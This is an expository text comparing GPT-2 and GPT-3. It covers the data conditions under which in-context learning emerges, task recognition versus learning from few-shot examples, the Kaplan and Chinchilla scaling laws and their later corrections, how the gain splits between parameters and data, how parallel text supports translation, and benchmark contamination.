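Nobody designed GPT-2 or GPT-3 to learn from examples in the prompt, and their training objective includes no explicit term for it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the training data. Rare words in ordinary text tend to come in bursts. For example, a character's surname may occur fifty times in one chapter but be absent from almost every other document. A model gains much more from using the name's earlier appearances in the chapter than from storing the name in its parameters.

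The researchers tested the idea with images of 1,623 different handwritten characters from many alphabets, because they could control the statistics of this data. A small transformer received eight characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then had to give the label of a ninth. Labels were mostly fixed throughout training, so the model could memorize them. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label, so the model could also copy the answer. The test used characters the model had never seen and assigned them new labels in each sequence, so the model could only get the answer from the context.

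As the number of bursty sequences in training rose, the models did better on this test and worse at recalling memorized labels. Raising the number of character types from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same two effects. So did giving a character several possible labels, much as words have several meanings. In-context learning required both bursts and many rare types.

GPT-3 is good at both recalling facts and using examples, so this trade-off needs explaining. In further experiments, Chan and colleagues made some characters much more common than others. A single model had both abilities when the second most common character appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, roughly as words do in many languages. The model memorized the common characters and relied on the context for the rest. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn from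 context on the same data, even with the same number of parameters.

These were small models trained on pictures, so the results show what kind of data can produce in-context learning, but not that it arose this way in GPT-3. The results also fit well with induction heads, since copying helps only if things recur. But GPT-2's training text must have had bursts of rare words too, so this explanation accounts for why both models could learn from context at all but doesn't explain why GPT-3 was so much better at it.

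### Does the model learn the task or recognize it?

Brown and colleagues thought that whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or already knows it from training depends on the task. It seemed likely to learn from the prompt how to unscramble words and use made-up ones, but it must have learned to translate during training.

Translation scores support the view that examples in the prompt mostly help a model recognize a task it can already do. Sixty-four sentence pairs cannot teach a model French, yet they raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's French-to-English score from 3.1 to 31.1. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 20.6 without examples, mostly because it was better at recognizing the request, since even the 350-million-parameter model scored 25.5 with examples. Similarly, GPT-3 solved 76.9% of two-digit sums with no examples and 99.6% with one, and one solved sum can't have taught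 it to add.

Sometimes examples show a model only the form of the answer. On WiC, the yes-or-no test of word meanings, all eight models scored 0% without examples. Guessing would get half right, so they presumably answered in a form the scoring did not accept. With one example, all of them scored about 50%, which is no better than chance.

#### The "disappointing paper" dispute

The blogger Nostalgebraist criticised GPT-3 early on, in a May 2020 post titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. Nostalgebraist thought GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance, because it showed what much larger transformers could do, while GPT-3 was only the next step in size. Few-shot learning was supposed to be the new part, but Nostalgebraist found it unimpressive because scores on many tests levelled off well below those of fine-tuned models. In practice, spending a few days preparing labelled examples for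 fine-tuning usually gave better results than anything possible without them.

Commenters raised several objections:

- Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the value of GPT-3 lay in confirming a prediction. It had been easy to speculate that larger models would keep improving, and now someone had shown it.
- Another commenter pointed to tests on which the smaller models got nowhere and the largest suddenly improved. A flat curve up to 175 billion parameters might therefore still turn upwards. Nostalgebraist thought that most of these jumps looked like noise.
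- On WiC, one of the tests where GPT-3 seemed stuck, a user named Matt Brockman had closed half the gap to fine-tuned models just by rewording the prompt.

The WiC result is evidence against the claim that GPT-3 had reached its limit, but it supports the suspicion that few-shot scores are a poor measure of what a model can do. The writer Gwern, who was much more impressed by the model, also distrusted benchmark graphs, and in *scaling hypothesis* (2020) he urged readers to look at samples of GPT-3's writing.

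Nostalgebraist developed the criticism in a later post, *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021). A few-shot score reflects both how well the model identifies the intended task and how well it can do it. Larger models improve at both, but people tend to credit the whole gain to the second. On most tests GPT-3 did about as well as the far smaller BERT-Large did after fine-tuning, so the abilities were hardly new. The comparison is not quite fair, because fine-tuning may teach a model new abilities as well as bring out existing ones. But the point about mixed scores seems right, and the translation figures above show this mixture.

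The same post describes experiments by another blogger, janus, who found that the clarity of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples. Once a prompt made the task clear enough, further examples did not help. A single example could even make the results worse, because GPT-3 sometimes treated the content of a sample translation as relevant to the next sentence. This would also explain why one example lowered every model's score on LAMBADA. Nostalgebraist later reviewed the original post and withdrew some minor points, but judged that it "holds up well in hindsight".

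#### Experiments with wrong labels

A more direct test is to give examples that contradict what the model learned in training. If the examples only identify the task, wrong labels should do little harm, and Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that random labels made little difference. Lu, Chen and colleagues went further and reversed the labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). In one task, every positive film review in the prompt carried the label "negative" and every negative one "positive". They still scored answers against the original labels, so a model that ignores the reversed labels should keep its high score, and one that fully adopts the reversed rule should fall far below 50%.

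With all labels reversed, the GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to about 50%, which fits neither account. The examples weakened what the models had learned in training but did not replace it. A later OpenAI model of undisclosed size, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed rule. Versions of PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%.

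Lu and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task, so a model had to infer from the examples what each label meant. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one test of whether a statement follows from a text, PaLM did no better than guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters but clearly better at 540 billion. All three sizes were trained on the same data, so this improvement came from size.

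They concluded that models gain the ability to override prior knowledge as they get larger. For the OpenAI models this conclusion is partly circular, because they classed even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as "small" for behaving like the small ones. Training also affects this ability. Versions of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions could no longer get below 50% with reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability, although that training included no reversed labels.

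*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a result for small models that agrees with the GPT-3 result. After receiving examples with reversed labels, the models gave the reversed label for 51.6% of the reviews in one film-review dataset and 52.6% in another. Guessing would produce about the same percentages, so these models had not learned the new rule either.

Recognizing a familiar task therefore explains much of how examples helped GPT-3, especially in translation and arithmetic. It cannot explain how the largest models handle "foo" and "bar", because they could not have learned in training which label meant what. Even there, they may recognize a familiar task and learn only the names of the answers. The best evidence that GPT-3 itself learned something new from examples is still the unscrambling tasks, where scores kept rising long after the first example. The rise in few-shot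 scores from GPT-2 to GPT-3 reflects both better skills and better recognition of the task, and the scores alone cannot show how much each contributed.

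## How loss falls as parameters, data and compute grow

Benchmark scores depend on the prompt, the scoring method and how well the model identifies the task. The loss, which is the average surprise per token on unseen text, avoids most of these problems and changes much more regularly with size. In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the loss, which give a rough estimate of how much better GPT-3 should be than GPT-2 at predicting text. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that one of the study's main recommendations was wrong, and that GPT-3 had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on.

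### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that increasing a language model's parameters tenfold multiplies its loss by about 0.84. By their formula, models with 1.5, 15 and 150 billion parameters should have losses of 2.30, 1.93 and 1.62 nats. Both steps reduce loss by the same percentage, but the second reduces it by fewer nats and adds ten times as many parameters.

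On ordinary axes this relationship is a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 10 is as far from 1 as 100 is from 10. Every tenfold increase in parameters then moves the point the same distance to the right and the same distance down, which produces a straight line. The algebra gives the same result. If L = (k/N)^α, then

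log L = α log k − α log N

which is a line with slope −α. The exponent α measures how fast the loss falls.

A pure power law can't hold forever, because it would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and text is partly unpredictable. Many researchers therefore add a constant, the irreducible loss E, so that L = E + A/N^α. Only the excess above E then forms a straight line on a log-log plot, so one has to estimate E before drawing it. *From Approximation to Emergence: A Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, since the slope can differ from one range to another.

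### The 2020 measurements

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2. Their parameter counts exclude the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers) because the trends looked cleaner without them, a choice that later turned out to matter.

To measure the effect of size, they trained models on the whole dataset until they had nearly stopped improving. To measure the effect of data, they trained a model with 36 layers on subsets of the text, and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer fell. The results fit two power laws:

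L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the dataset. The first formula applies when there is ample data, and the second when the model is large enough. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters or 1,500 times as much data. The two large constants have no fundamental meaning because they depend on how the text is split into tokens.

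The power law fitted better than alternatives such as a logarithm. The network's shape had little effect on the loss. The loss also fell on text unlike the training data, such as books and Wikipedia, though it stayed higher than on text similar to the training data by a roughly constant amount.

A third formula covers the case where both parameters and data are limited:

L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

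Nc and αN are the constant and exponent from the first formula, and Dc and αD are those from the second. The first term in the bracket represents the shortage of parameters and the second the shortage of data. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to L(N). With unlimited parameters, it reduces to L(D). If one term is much larger than the other, reducing the smaller one hardly lowers the loss. To keep the two terms in balance, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data. The formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, where a single pass through the text took only 40 updates.

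### The formulas applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3

For GPT-2, L(N) gives a loss of ((8.8 × 10¹³) / (1.5 × 10⁹))^0.076, or about 2.30 nats. For GPT-3, it gives 1.60 nats. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 10 and 5.

This calculation leaves out the limits on data. The joint formula includes them, but it requires a token count for GPT-2's training text, and the best available figure is 9.5 billion, an estimate based on the size of WebText. The ratio αN/αD is 0.076/0.095, or 0.8.

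| Step | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training tokens, D | about 9.5 billion | 300 billion |
| Parameter term, (Nc/N)^0.8 | 6,530 | 145 |
| Data term, Dc/D | 5,680 | 180 |
| Sum of the terms | 12,210 | 325 |
| Predicted loss, sum^0.095 | 2.44 nats | 1.73 nats |
| Predicted perplexity | 11.5 | 5.7 |

These figures are predictions of the loss on WebText2, while GPT-3 trained on a different mix of text. The joint formula also assumes that training continues until the loss on held-out text stops falling, but GPT-2's was still falling when its training ended. The constants are also uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues got slightly different values when they fitted the joint formula directly instead of taking its constants from the two separate laws. Those values would give losses of 2.38 nats for GPT-2 and 1.66 for GPT-3. The predicted drop is about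 0.7 nats in every version.

The Penn Treebank scores allow a rough check. Loss on that dataset fell by 0.56 nats per word, or about 0.4 nats per token if a word averages 1.4 tokens, as in WebText2. That is well short of the 0.7 the formula predicts, but because the dataset is oddly formatted, the shortfall is only weak evidence against the formula.

### Dividing a compute budget

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times as large and train on 1.9 times as many tokens.

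This advice seems to contradict their own exponents, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because doubling the data lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters. The explanation is that L(D) describes models trained until they stop improving, and most of that training is inefficient. Kaplan and colleagues had another formula for runs that stop earlier:

L(N, S) = (Nc/N)^0.077 + (Sc/S)^0.76

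S is the number of parameter updates, adjusted for the amount of text in each, and Sc is a constant. The second term shrinks ten times as fast as the first in percentage terms. At the best split of the budget, shifting a little compute from updates to parameters lowers the first term as much as it raises the second, which happens when the second term is about a tenth of the first. So training should stop while the loss is still about 10% above its eventual level, and the compute saved should go into a larger model.

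OpenAI followed this advice only in part when it trained GPT-3. For the compute it used, the fitted rule gives a model of roughly 500 billion parameters, but OpenAI trained a smaller model for longer.

#### The GPT-3 test

Kaplan and colleagues predicted that when compute is used optimally, the loss is (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is the compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so its predicted loss is 1.76 nats, close to the 1.73 predicted by the joint formula.

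Brown and colleagues tested the trend with the eight models in the GPT-3 series and six much smaller ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The power law continued over a further hundredfold increase in compute with only slight deviation, if any. This is good evidence for the trend, because Kaplan and colleagues had published it before GPT-3 existed. But such an increase lowers the predicted loss by only about 21%, so a gentle bend in the curve would be hard to see. The test also couldn't show whether a smaller model trained on more text would have reached a lower loss with the same compute.

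#### A predicted breakdown

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas would eventually contradict each other. Under their rule, training text grows so slowly with compute that the loss predicted from compute must at some point fall below L(D), the lowest loss achievable with that much text. The two curves cross at around 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats, though they warned that this estimate was very uncertain and could be off by a factor of ten either way.

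They expected the scaling laws to break down at or before that point, and conjectured that models there would have extracted all the reliable information in text, making 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. The crossing seemed remote when they wrote, but reaching it would take about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days of compute, only about three times what GPT-3 used.

### The Chinchilla correction

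DeepMind's study, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

1. They trained models of various sizes for four different lengths each. For every amount of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss.
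2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. Plotted against size, the losses formed a valley, because small models had too few parameters and large ones too little data. They fitted a parabola to each valley to find the lowest point.
3. They fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs and calculated the best split from it.

| | Growth of best model size | Growth of best token count | Tokens needed for 175 billion parameters |
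|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | |
| Method 1 | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.7 trillion |
| Method 2 | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 4.3 trillion |
| Method 3 | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 12.0 trillion |

All three methods imply that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The first two give a best ratio of a little over 20 tokens per parameter for models of this size. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. At a ratio of 20, the same compute could have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. For a budget like GPT-3's, the two studies' recommended model sizes differ by a factor of ten.

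The formula from the third method is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the irreducible loss, the second is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having finite training data. For GPT-3 the second term is about 0.06 nats and the third about 0.25, so the model was limited more by its data than by its size. The total of 2.00 is not comparable with the 1.73 calculated above, because DeepMind used different text and tokenization.

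To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. On Natural Questions, with 64 examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 35.5%, Gopher 28.2% and GPT-3 29.9%. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), so not all of its lead over Gopher came from the new balance between parameters and data.

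Hoffmann and colleagues ran a smaller, cleaner test with a budget of 10²¹ operations. For that budget, the Kaplan rule gives a model of 4.68 billion parameters and DeepMind's first method gives one of 2.86 billion. The team trained a model close to each size with otherwise similar settings, and the smaller model had the lower final loss.

The correction also largely removes the predicted breakdown. If the number of tokens grows as C^0.50, the limit set by L(D) falls as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the C^−0.050 predicted from compute, so any crossing moves to much larger compute. Developers have since gone well past the original crossing. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 44 times the compute at that point. Since the model has 405 billion parameters, this implies roughly 16 trillion training tokens, where the Kaplan rule would have used about one trillion. In hindsight,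 the contradiction Kaplan and colleagues found was a sign that their rule prescribed too little data.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Training usually works best if the rate falls towards the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all runs and measured the loss partway through, when the rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so short runs looked worse than they should. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this had distorted the comparison between model size and data.

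The effect on the loss is real, but two later studies found that it explains little of the disagreement. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan result and then changed one thing at a time, using two datasets and models with 5 to 901 million parameters. The table shows the exponent for the best model size after each change.

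| | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the Kaplan set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting values are higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then corrected it to 0.73 to account for the amount of text per update.

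The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count misses about 10% of the compute in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. The warm-up is the early part of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up for every model size, and for some small models it lasted as long as the whole run should have. Those models needed extra tokens to finish it, which made small models look more dependent on data than they were. Matching the learning-rate schedule lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final settings gave the Chinchilla result without any decay in the learning rate.

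*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap to the Kaplan study leaving out embedding parameters. One of that study's small models, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters by the usual formula, but its embedding table had another 6.4 million. In GPT-3, embeddings make up less than 0.5% of the total. Leaving them out makes the size of small models seem to grow much faster with compute than it does.

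Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss formula to simulate training runs at the model sizes in the Kaplan study, leaving embedding parameters out of the count. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.74 to C^0.78, depending on the constants. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a much smaller effect.

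The two studies weigh the causes of the Kaplan study's error differently, partly because Pearce and Song started from the corrected exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88 and so had more to explain. They agree that the Chinchilla exponent is about right and that the error came mostly from small models. The error mattered in practice because the Kaplan rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

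### How well the numbers have held up

The finding that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate has held up better than the constants in the Chinchilla formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from DeepMind's plots and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants in the paper made the predictions worse. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs and DeepMind probably did fewer than 500.

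With the corrected fit, the formula is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The best model size now grows as C^0.51, in line with the first two methods. This also explains why the third method gave an estimate of 12 trillion tokens when the others gave about four trillion. For GPT-3, limited parameters still add 0.06 nats to the loss, but limited data now adds 0.13 instead of 0.25. GPT-3 was still short of data, though by less than the original formula implied.

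The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the rule that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows only because the exponents for parameters and data are almost equal. If both exponents are 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires the constant in the data term to be about 2.85 times the constant in the parameter term. If the data constant were 10% larger, the best ratio would be about 26.

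DeepMind's second method, which many other laboratories adopted, is biased because it fits parabolas to valley-shaped loss curves that are not true parabolas. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the fitted minimum can therefore be in the wrong place even with perfect data. The error grows when the exponents differ or the tested sizes are not centred on the best one. On Meta's published data for Llama 3, the second method gave a token count about 60% higher than the third, but following it would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute. The curves are shallow near the minimum, so a developer can miss the best ratio of tokens to parameters by a lot and waste little compute. GPT-3's ratio was off by a factor of more than ten.

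Many developers now deliberately train models on more text per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, which can outweigh the extra cost of training. Czech and colleagues say this is typical for small and medium-sized models, while developers still often train their largest ones close to that ratio.

Fitted scaling laws also depend heavily on choices that papers often don't report. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that many omitted details needed to reproduce their results, and its own fits showed that such choices can change the law considerably. One such choice is the fitting program's starting values. DeepMind's third method tries 4,500 combinations of them and keeps the best result, but according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the range and spacing of those values rest purely on a rule of thumb.

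Small models may still be useful for studying scaling, even though they misled Kaplan and colleagues. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws hold even at a few million parameters if researchers tune the training carefully, but that extrapolating from them requires caution. Porian and colleagues similarly found that much of the error disappeared once they tuned the small models properly.

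The Chinchilla formula may also have the wrong form. It adds separate terms for the loss due to limited parameters and limited data, so the benefit of more data doesn't depend on the model's size. In the Kaplan formula it does, because the sum of the two terms is raised to a power. *Skaling* (2026) combines this feature with separate exponents like those in the Chinchilla formula. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula cut the error in predicting larger models from 1.48 to 0.47, but on the most distant predictions the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.32.

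Extrapolating far is difficult with any of these formulas. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates, and that estimates of the irreducible loss, or floor, are tied to estimates of the slope. A higher floor with a steeper slope can fit the same data about as well as a lower floor with a gentler slope. For example, the original and corrected versions of the Chinchilla formula give GPT-3 almost the same loss, 2.00 and 2.01 nats, but the original puts it 0.31 nats above the floor and the corrected version only 0.19.

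## How much came from parameters and how much from data

GPT-3 had more parameters than GPT-2 and a context window twice as long, and it was trained on more text, including other kinds of text. Because these all changed at once, the two models' scores are not enough to tell which change mattered. Separating the effects would take a model of GPT-2's size trained on GPT-3's text, and one of GPT-3's size trained on WebText, GPT-2's training text. OpenAI trained a model close to the first, but never published a 175-billion-parameter model trained on WebText.

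### A model of GPT-2's size trained on GPT-3's text

GPT-3 XL, the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 series, is close in size to GPT-2. It differs from GPT-2 mainly in its training text and how long it was trained. The full GPT-3 was trained on the same text as XL but is larger. The last column shows the share of the total gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 that XL achieved.

| Test | Examples given to XL and GPT-3 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 XL | GPT-3 | Share of gain reached by XL |
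|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy without a word filter | none | 52.7 | 63.6 | 76.2 | 46% |
| CoQA, F1 | none | 55 | 65.3 | 81.5 | 39% |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 64 | 4.1 | 9.7 | 29.9 | 22% |
| French to English, BLEU | 64 | 11.5 | 31.1 | 39.2 | 71% |
| English to French, BLEU | 64 | 5 | 21.5 | 32.6 | 60% |

On these figures, the new text and longer training account for most of the gain in translation but only about a fifth of the gain in recalling facts, as measured by Natural Questions. The low share is surprising because the answers come largely from Wikipedia, which Radford and colleagues had removed from GPT-2's training text. XL's training covered Wikipedia more than three times, yet the model answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly.

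The step from XL to GPT-3 is the cleaner comparison of the two, though GPT-3 took 132 times as much compute to train. GPT-3 also had only 1.7 training tokens per parameter, far below the Chinchilla ratio, while XL had about 227. The comparison therefore probably understates what 175 billion well-trained parameters could do.

GPT-3 XL differs from GPT-2 in more than its training data. It has half as many layers, about 14% fewer parameters, partly sparse attention and a longer context window. The longer window can't matter much for LAMBADA, whose passages are short, but it leaves room for more worked examples in the translation and trivia prompts. The "data" effect itself combines more distinct text, more training and different kinds of text.

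The LAMBADA results give a hint about which of the changes from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mattered on that test. GPT-2 came in four sizes, each close to that of a model in the GPT-3 series. The table shows the models' perplexity on the missing last word, which the word filter does not affect.

| Approximate parameters | Trained on WebText | Trained on GPT-3's text | Difference in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 35.1 | 18.6 | 0.64 |
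| 350 million | 15.6 | 9.1 | 0.54 |
| 760 million | 10.9 | 6.5 | 0.51 |
| 1.3–1.5 billion | 8.6 | 5.4 | 0.46 |

The kind of text explains the gains on LAMBADA better than the amount. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and books made up about 16% of GPT-3's training mix, while GPT-2's WebText consisted of web pages. More text alone should have helped the smallest models least, because they have too few parameters to make use of it. The joint loss formula of Kaplan and colleagues predicts a gain of less than 0.05 nats for a model with 120 million parameters and about 0.13 for one with 1.5 billion. The formula describes average loss over all tokens, so the sizes of these gains can't be compared with those on LAMBADA, but on LAMBADA the smaller models gained more.

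### Why no single percentage is right

The shares above also depend on which change comes first. The same formula can fill in the model that OpenAI never published, using the estimate of 9.5 billion tokens for WebText. It gives these losses in nats:

| | 9.5 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.44 | 2.31 |
| 175 billion parameters | 2.28 | 1.73 |

Adding only text lowers the loss by 0.13 nats and adding only parameters lowers it by 0.16, but adding both lowers it by 0.71, so most of the gain comes from the combination. A model needs both enough text to learn from and enough parameters to store what it learns. The extra text accounts for 18% of the improvement if it is added first, as in the comparison through XL, and 77% if it is added after the parameters.

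The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a different answer because it adds the two effects. It attributes 0.25 nats of the improvement to parameters and 0.33 to text, whichever is scaled up first, or less to text if GPT-2 went through WebText several times. Researchers have not settled which form is right, so it is defensible to credit either size or data with most of the improvement.

### Translation

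Translation looks like the clearest case of an ability that came from data. GPT-2's training text had only 10 MB of French left in it, and other researchers typically used some 500 times as much to train translation systems without paired sentences. *Beyond English* (2025) puts French at 1.8% of GPT-3's text, or about 3.6 billion words (its table labels them tokens, but OpenAI counted words). That is roughly 2,000 times as much as GPT-2 had.

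Size still contributed to this, because it influenced the choice of text. Brown and colleagues explain that OpenAI had kept GPT-2's text to English because it was concerned about the model's capacity, and that it included more text in other languages once GPT-3 had over a hundred times the parameters.

A model needs much less text in a language to translate from it than to translate into it. GPT-3's training data contained less than a tenth as much Romanian as French. Given 64 examples, GPT-3 scored 39.5 from Romanian into English, about the same as from French, but only 21.0 from English into Romanian, compared with 32.6 into French. Brown and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was the tokenizer, which they had reused from GPT-2 and which was built from almost entirely English text. GPT-2 also scored better translating into English than out of it, which Radford and colleagues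 attributed to its strong grasp of English.

The amount of French may matter less than whether some of it appears alongside its translation. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this using models with 1.35 billion parameters, 24 layers and a width of 2,048, almost the same shape as GPT-3 XL. For each language pair, they trained a model on 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of the other language. They then trained more models from scratch, some without any documents that mixed the two languages (about 2% of the total) and others with only certain kinds of mixed documents put back.

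| Training text | English to French, BLEU | French to English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 25.4 | 28.6 |
| No mixed-language documents | 12.1 | 15.3 |
| Only parallel documents put back | 22.7 | 28.8 |
| Only code-switching documents put back | 17.4 | 18.7 |

Parallel documents contain a text and its translation, such as a thesis with abstracts in two languages or a bilingual holiday-rental listing. Code-switching documents move between languages without translating. Parallel documents made up only about 0.4% of the English–French set, yet adding them back restored nearly all the lost translation ability. Translations from the models trained without mixed-language documents still conveyed the gist but lost details. One German translation left out the word "immediately", and another turned "kids" into "family".

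GPT-3 XL scored 26.1 and 32.2, probably measured with the same BLEU program, which is nearly the same as the model trained on all documents. French made up less than 2% of XL's training text, compared with half of the other model's. The comparison is rough because XL had more examples in its prompt, but it suggests that a few billion words of French were enough for a model of this size. Some English pages in GPT-2's training text quoted a French phrase and then explained it. These are small pieces of parallel text, which may explain how GPT-2 could translate at all.

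*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) also found that such accidental translations matter. The training text of Google's PaLM contained over 30 million translation pairs that nobody had put there on purpose. In small-scale experiments, removing this kind of material hurt translation substantially, though less as the models grew. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that timing matters too, because a model given all its parallel text at the start of training learned to translate and then lost the ability completely after that text ran out.

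Brown and colleagues did not count the translation pairs in GPT-3's text, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Trained on the same text, the 125-million-parameter model scored only 5.0 from French into English, below GPT-2, while the 350-million-parameter model scored 25.5. Good translation required both French text and a modest number of parameters. Going from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters added another 8 to 11 points.

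### Test questions in the training text

A larger collection of web pages is more likely to contain the questions researchers later use to test models, a problem called contamination. A model might then score well by remembering answers, and the higher score would look like a benefit of more data or parameters.

To prevent this, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark, and removed each match along with the 200 characters on either side. If this split a document into more than ten pieces, they deleted the whole document. They ignored runs that occurred in more than ten documents, since these were mostly stock phrases. But because of a bug, the filter failed on long documents such as books.

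After training, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measured how overlap between the test and training data had affected GPT-3's scores. The paper flagged any test item that shared a run of words with a training document, usually 8 to 13 words depending on the test. It then compared GPT-3's score on all items with the score on the unflagged ones. The method deliberately flags too many items, partly because it searched the whole collection, although training used only about 40% of the filtered Common Crawl text.

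| Test | Items flagged | Score, all items | Score, unflagged items | Marked as suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 | yes |
| Winograd | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 | yes |
| German to English | 25% | 43.0 | 40.8 | no |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic about a passage) | 94% | 36.5 | 29.5 | no |
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 | no |
| CoQA | 64% | 86.0 | 87.1 | no |
| English to French | 14% | 39.9 | 40.3 | no |
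| Natural Questions | 1% | 29.9 | 29.8 | no |

These scores come from a separate run with different examples, so some differ slightly from the main results. The paper's text gives a lower flagged share for Winograd, 45%.

Unflagged items may be harder than flagged ones, so a lower score on them does not prove memorization. On PIQA, a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, though it had far less capacity to memorize. Brown and colleagues therefore suspected that the flagged questions were easier, but they could not prove it and marked the score. For DROP, every match they inspected contained the passage but no questions or answers. The flagged German items matched news snippets in one language, without the translation.

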